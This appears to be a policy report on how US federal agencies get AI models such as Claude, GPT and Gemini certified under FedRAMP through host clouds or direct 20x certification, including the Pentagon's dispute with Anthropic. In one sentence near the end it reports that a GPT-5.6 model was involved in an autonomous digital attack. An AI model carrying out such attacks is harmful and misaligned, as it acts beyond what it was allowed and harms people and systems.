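Agencies also wanted to keep sensitive data within a boundary they understood. GSA and DHS allowed staff to use commercial generative AI only with public information, according to GAO, and VA barred its staff from entering its sensitive data into public chatbots. Staff could use a model inside an approved environment to work on documents that those rules kept out of ordinary ChatGPT. GSA's privacy policy for USAi states that the companies supplying the models cannot see prompts, responses or uploaded files.

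GSA's later documents are less clear on this point. Its June 2026 assessment of how its own staff use USAi (GSA, 2026) lists prompts and responses among the information GSA shares with "AI service providers", under contracts that forbid training on government data. Those providers may be the host clouds, but an agency relying on the earlier promise should ask GSA who they are.

Treasury's experience suggests that an agency could control its data without using a large cloud. Treasury set ChatGPT Enterprise to delete uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days. It also sends prompts and conversations to its own security center, and says that OpenAI does not train on them. But Treasury had to arrange and document these protections for a new supplier, while an agency already using Azure or GovCloud could reuse much of its existing security work.

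### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year. The offers came through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates prices for the whole government. GSA had just added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main purchasing schedule, which gave agencies a way to buy them.

A GSA spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the labs still needed to seek FedRAMP authorization to offer their technology directly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that an agency needed an authorization before it could put federal information into ChatGPT Enterprise. An agency could therefore buy the product for a dollar but could not use it for most of its work.

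The deadline made this harder because if an agency needed a year for its ATO, as State did for StateChat, the trial would end just as staff could start using the product properly. GSA considered sharing its authorization documents for ChatGPT Enterprise to help other agencies move faster. It also began discussing priority reviews for AI companies, which led to a fast track for chatbots later that month.

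Anthropic's one-dollar offer also did not replace the clouds. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that the deal covered Claude through government accounts, and that agencies needing the API could use Google Cloud or Bedrock. An agency that wanted to build Claude into its own software, such as the case-file tool described earlier, would need a cloud host with or without the offer.

### What the hosted route cost agencies

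The most visible drawback was the age of the models. Anthropic released Claude 4 on May 22, 2025, the day before Amazon announced approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, which was 11 months old. In June, Anthropic wrote only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 "may be added" to the approved models in GovCloud. The older model was probably good enough for summarizing memos, but agencies that wanted to write software with it were at a greater disadvantage, because the newer versions were much better at coding.

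Defense users could get Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Vertex AI only at IL2, which does not allow sensitive unclassified data. For data at IL4 or IL5, they could use the older Claude models on Bedrock.

Features arrived late as well. Amazon's May 2025 announcement was also the first to extend the approval to four Bedrock tools:

- Agents, which carry out tasks with several steps
- Guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model
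- Knowledge Bases, which let a model consult an agency's own files
- Model Evaluation, which compares how well models perform

Bedrock had been authorized for nine months by then. During that time, an agency that needed a filter or document search authorized at FedRAMP High in GovCloud had to build its own or wait.

A hosted model service also gives an agency only an API, so someone still has to build the chat window, manage accounts and store conversations. OpenAI offered a partial solution in ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that comes with an interface but that the agency has to run itself on Azure. According to OpenAI, it includes saved conversations, file uploads, shared custom assistants and an administrator console.

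Getting models through the large clouds also made agencies dependent on a few companies. In 2025 an agency that wanted Gemini had to use Google's cloud, and one that wanted OpenAI's leading models through an authorized host had to use Microsoft's. Claude was available on two clouds, but at different defense levels and in different versions. The host decided which models to submit for approval and when, and an agency facing a delay could do little except move to another cloud.

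Platforms that offer several models can reduce dependence on any one lab. GSA advertises USAi's API as a way to avoid lock-in to a single provider, and State gave the same reason for choosing Foundry, saying Foundry's users could "instantly switch between models". In early 2026, a presidential directive forced State to drop Claude. It soon moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). But staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had to move them to another model, and the chatbot's information ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. State also remained dependent on Palantir, which it had described as the only company able to meet all its requirements.

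## 2026: Faster model additions, direct certification and the dispute over Claude

In 2025 a model could be close to a year old before an agency could use it at FedRAMP High. FedRAMP's 2026 rules let cloud companies add models without asking first. By November, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, each had a certified AI product of its own. Anthropic's Claude was still available through Amazon's and Google's certified clouds, but the president had ordered agencies to stop using it.

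### Notice instead of permission

FedRAMP issues two types of certification. The older, Rev5, relies mainly on written descriptions of security controls. The newer, FedRAMP 20x, relies on automated evidence and measured outcomes. The large clouds hold Rev5 certifications. The new change rules apply to both types.

Under the older procedure, a company needed approval before it made a significant change. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the company classifies each change itself:

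1. A change that would move the whole service to another certification class needs a new assessment.
2. A routine change, such as an ordinary patch or extra capacity, needs no notice.
3. A "transformative" change, which alters the service's risks or what customers must do to stay secure, needs notice in advance.
4. Any other significant change is "adaptive", and the company reports it afterward.

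As in the last version of the older procedure, adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it exposes no federal data to new services, while adding an AI capability that affects the data in a different way is transformative.

| Stage | Adaptive change | Transformative change |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | No notice | Initial plans 30 business days ahead, final plans 10 business days ahead |
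| After finishing | Notice within 10 business days, with any new risks | Notice within 5 business days |
| After verification | No separate notice | Notice within 5 business days, with any new risks and assessment report |

Amazon can classify the addition of a new Claude version to Bedrock in GovCloud as an adaptive change if the model runs on the same servers and behind the same access controls as the last one. It can then deploy the model, check that the configuration is secure, and notify agencies up to two weeks later. The notice must explain what changes for customers, including any settings they need to adjust. An agency's developers could be using the model before its security staff know about it. If Amazon instead let Claude send prompts to another company's service, agencies would probably get six weeks' warning.

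A lot depends on how the provider classifies the change. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP made the provider "solely responsible" for that decision and did not require it to consult an assessor about an adaptive change. The final rules add a requirement that the provider keep records of its reasoning and show them to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP has a small staff, so it is unlikely to examine many of these records unless something goes wrong. It can also make a provider seek advance approval again as part of a corrective action plan.

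The rules become binding on different dates:

| Certification type | New certifications | Existing certifications | Grace period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev5 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |
| 20x | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | At the first independent assessment started after January 1, 2027 |

In early December 2026 the new rules were therefore still optional for the large clouds. Amazon has apparently adopted them already, because AWS's list of certified services directs customers to its Significant Change Notifications. When FedRAMP opened the process widely in February, it hoped most Rev5 providers would adopt it by the end of the year.

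The change also removes what FedRAMP saw as a major incentive for companies to offer separate government versions of their cloud services. OMB had told FedRAMP in M-24-15 not to "incentivize or require" such versions. Companies still have other reasons to keep them. GovCloud, for example, can host data subject to export controls on military technology.

### OpenAI on Amazon's cloud, and newer Claude models

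In the second half of May 2026, AWS (2026) told GovCloud customers that they could use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and open-weight GPT-OSS models, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron models. The models received approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on June 25, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Agencies that wanted OpenAI's leading models through a High-authorized host no longer had to use Microsoft.

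Approval came roughly 25 to 40 days after availability, compared with 204 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear how much of this large improvement came from the new change process, because AWS did not say which procedure it had used, and the Defense Department's levels need a separate approval in any case.

Claude Opus 4.8 arrived in GovCloud in the second half of June. An AWS newsletter (2026) described the OpenAI models as approved at FedRAMP High but Opus 4.8 only as "available". In July, AWS (2026) published instructions for switching Opus 4.8 on and explained how GovCloud isolates it, again without saying that it had FedRAMP approval. An agency should treat Opus 4.8 as uncertified until AWS lists it as certified on the status page for Bedrock models.

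The same caution applies to later arrivals. AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported that the model reached GovCloud in July. In late October, AWS (2026) listed OpenAI's Daybreak Red and xAI's Grok 4.7 as newly available there. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud for cyber defense. Public-sector security teams must apply to Anthropic for that access and also get their own agency's permission.

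The table shows the position in early December 2026. The companies update their records at different times, so the last column dates the evidence.

| Models and host | Shown as certified | Offered, but not shown as certified | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Azure Government | Azure OpenAI as a service, Class D; GPT-4o by name | GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and others, by name | August 2024 and April 2026 |
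| OpenAI on Bedrock in GovCloud | GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS, Class D | Daybreak Red | June to November 2026 |
| Claude on Bedrock in GovCloud | At least four versions, Class D, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | May to November 2026 |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Models on offer in April 2025, Class D | Later versions, by name | April 2025 and July 2026 |
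| Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Generally available Gemini models, Class D | None identified | November 2025 to October 2026 |

The figure of at least four Claude versions comes from AWS's May 2026 status page, which gave Claude 13 marks. At most nine of these, one per version, can be for the commercial regions, so at least four must be for GovCloud.

A model in the third column may still be covered, especially on Azure or Google Cloud. Microsoft (2024) announced that Azure OpenAI was approved "as a service", and the models it listed for Azure Government in April 2026 are part of that service. Google's approach is clearer because it certifies top-level services and explicitly excludes any component that is not yet authorized. Its July 2026 list includes the generative AI service and does not exclude Claude, so newer Claude versions are probably covered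 there.

### The direct route

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP opened a fast track for chatbots designed for routine use by federal workers. It was narrower than the 2024 framework, which had not been limited to chatbots. The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published required a product to:

- have business features such as single sign-on and different permissions for different users
- keep anything a model learned from an agency's data inside that agency's environment, unless the agency agreed otherwise
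- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers
- be on GSA's main purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the list, and OpenAI planned to finish certification at 20x Low by early November. When GSA announced the fast track, it said that 20x shortened authorization "from months to a few weeks", but acknowledged that the effort would delay other FedRAMP projects.

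Progress was slower than that suggests. Gemini for Government, Google's AI product for public bodies, received its 20x certification on January 21, 2026, five months after the fast track opened, though Google may not have applied immediately. ChatGPT eventually reached a higher level than OpenAI had first planned. As of November 3, 2026, the main AI products stood as follows, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*:

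| Product or company | FedRAMP 20x status |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Class C, pilot |
| Gemini for Government | Class B, pilot |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, full |
| Anthropic | In process |

No product of any kind had a 20x certification at Class D. A pilot certification is one that a company earned before FedRAMP published its 2026 rules. Perplexity was the first company to reach Class C under the full rules, which made its product available to GSA and the Department of Agriculture. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including at least one from Anthropic.

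FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but concedes that it lacks the data to show this. In June 2026, Google Cloud recorded only one agency ATO for Gemini for Government's 20x listing. That count is a weak measure of the product's popularity, because agencies can also use it under an older and higher certification.

### Why Gemini for Government has two classes

FedRAMP assigns a class to a certification package, and one product can be in two packages. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists both for Gemini for Government:

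| | Google Cloud package | Separate Gemini package |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Rev5 | 20x |
| Class | D (High) | B (Low) |
| Certified since | December 4, 2019 | January 21, 2026 |
| Listed assessor | Coalfire | FedRAMP itself |

The first package covers Google Cloud as a whole, including storage, databases and the service that runs Gemini. Gemini for Government is inside that boundary and uses those services. The second package covers Gemini for Government on its own, with different evidence and its own configuration guide. Google took that package only as far as Class B through 20x. Running a product on High-level services does not raise the class of its separate package, because FedRAMP still has to assess the product against that package's requirements.

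An agency with sensitive data should therefore cite the Class D package and follow Google's configuration for it. In a November 2025 version of its guidance for High, Google Cloud listed document uploads, model selection and all generally available Gemini models as approved. The Class B package provides less assurance, even though the agency's staff may see much the same chat window.

### Host cloud or direct certification

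| | Through a host cloud | Direct 20x certification |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class | D, and up to IL5 for some models | C |
| New models | The host decides when to offer them and seek approval | The developer can add them to its own certified product |
| Usual product | An API for building software | A finished application for staff |

Agencies still need a host for data that requires Class D. A direct product is probably the better choice for drafting, research and other office work at Class C or below, since it comes ready to use.

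The product types overlap more than they did in 2025. Perplexity's certification includes an API. Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro gained FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in GovCloud in June 2026. Gemini for Government is a finished product that agencies can use at Class D because Google, its developer, also owns the cloud.

Direct certification also seems to be faster for new models, although the evidence is limited. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 4, 2026, that GPT-5.6 models had reached agencies under ChatGPT Enterprise's existing certification. The newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's April list for Azure Government was GPT-5.1, and Amazon's June approval covered GPT-5.4. The comparison is imprecise because these sources are from different months. But OpenAI did not have to wait for another company to deploy the models, and the same change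 rules apply to both routes.

Faster access also has a drawback, because agencies have less outside experience of a model's faults to draw on, and neither route's certification tests for those faults. According to Kelley, the GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies only weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

### Why certification did not protect Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but its terms still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which describes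 the later court opinion.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA removed the company from USAi and its main purchasing schedule, and the State Department moved StateChat to an OpenAI model. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk to his department's systems. Three days later his department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

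Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two designations in separate courts because they rested on different legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI use. On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1 under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security.

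The court's majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorized national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic argued in an October 13 petition for rehearing that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

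Bedrock's certification could not have settled this argument, because it covered the security of the service and the Pentagon was objecting to the supplier. Amazon can prevent Anthropic from reading prompts or changing the copy of Claude that runs on Amazon's machines, but it does not control how Anthropic trains the model before delivery or what Anthropic changes in the next version. The Pentagon had approved two Claude models on Bedrock at IL4 and IL5 less than a year before it ordered Claude's removal.

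The dispute does not appear to have changed Claude's certification on either cloud. Amazon's status page still listed nine Claude versions in May 2026, three months after the president's order, and Bedrock was still certified at Class C and Class D in November. Amazon also kept adding Claude models to GovCloud. The evidence for Google Cloud is less direct because Google does not list Claude by name. However, its July scope list still included the service that offers Claude, with no exclusion for it.

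The D.C. Circuit's decision allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it on defense work. It is unclear whether the court had acted on Anthropic's petition by early December, or whether civilian agencies can use the company's models again. Anthropic's November 30 offer of Mythos to "U.S. public sector" security teams suggests that some government bodies can, but the phrase could include state and local governments, which the president's order to federal agencies did not cover.
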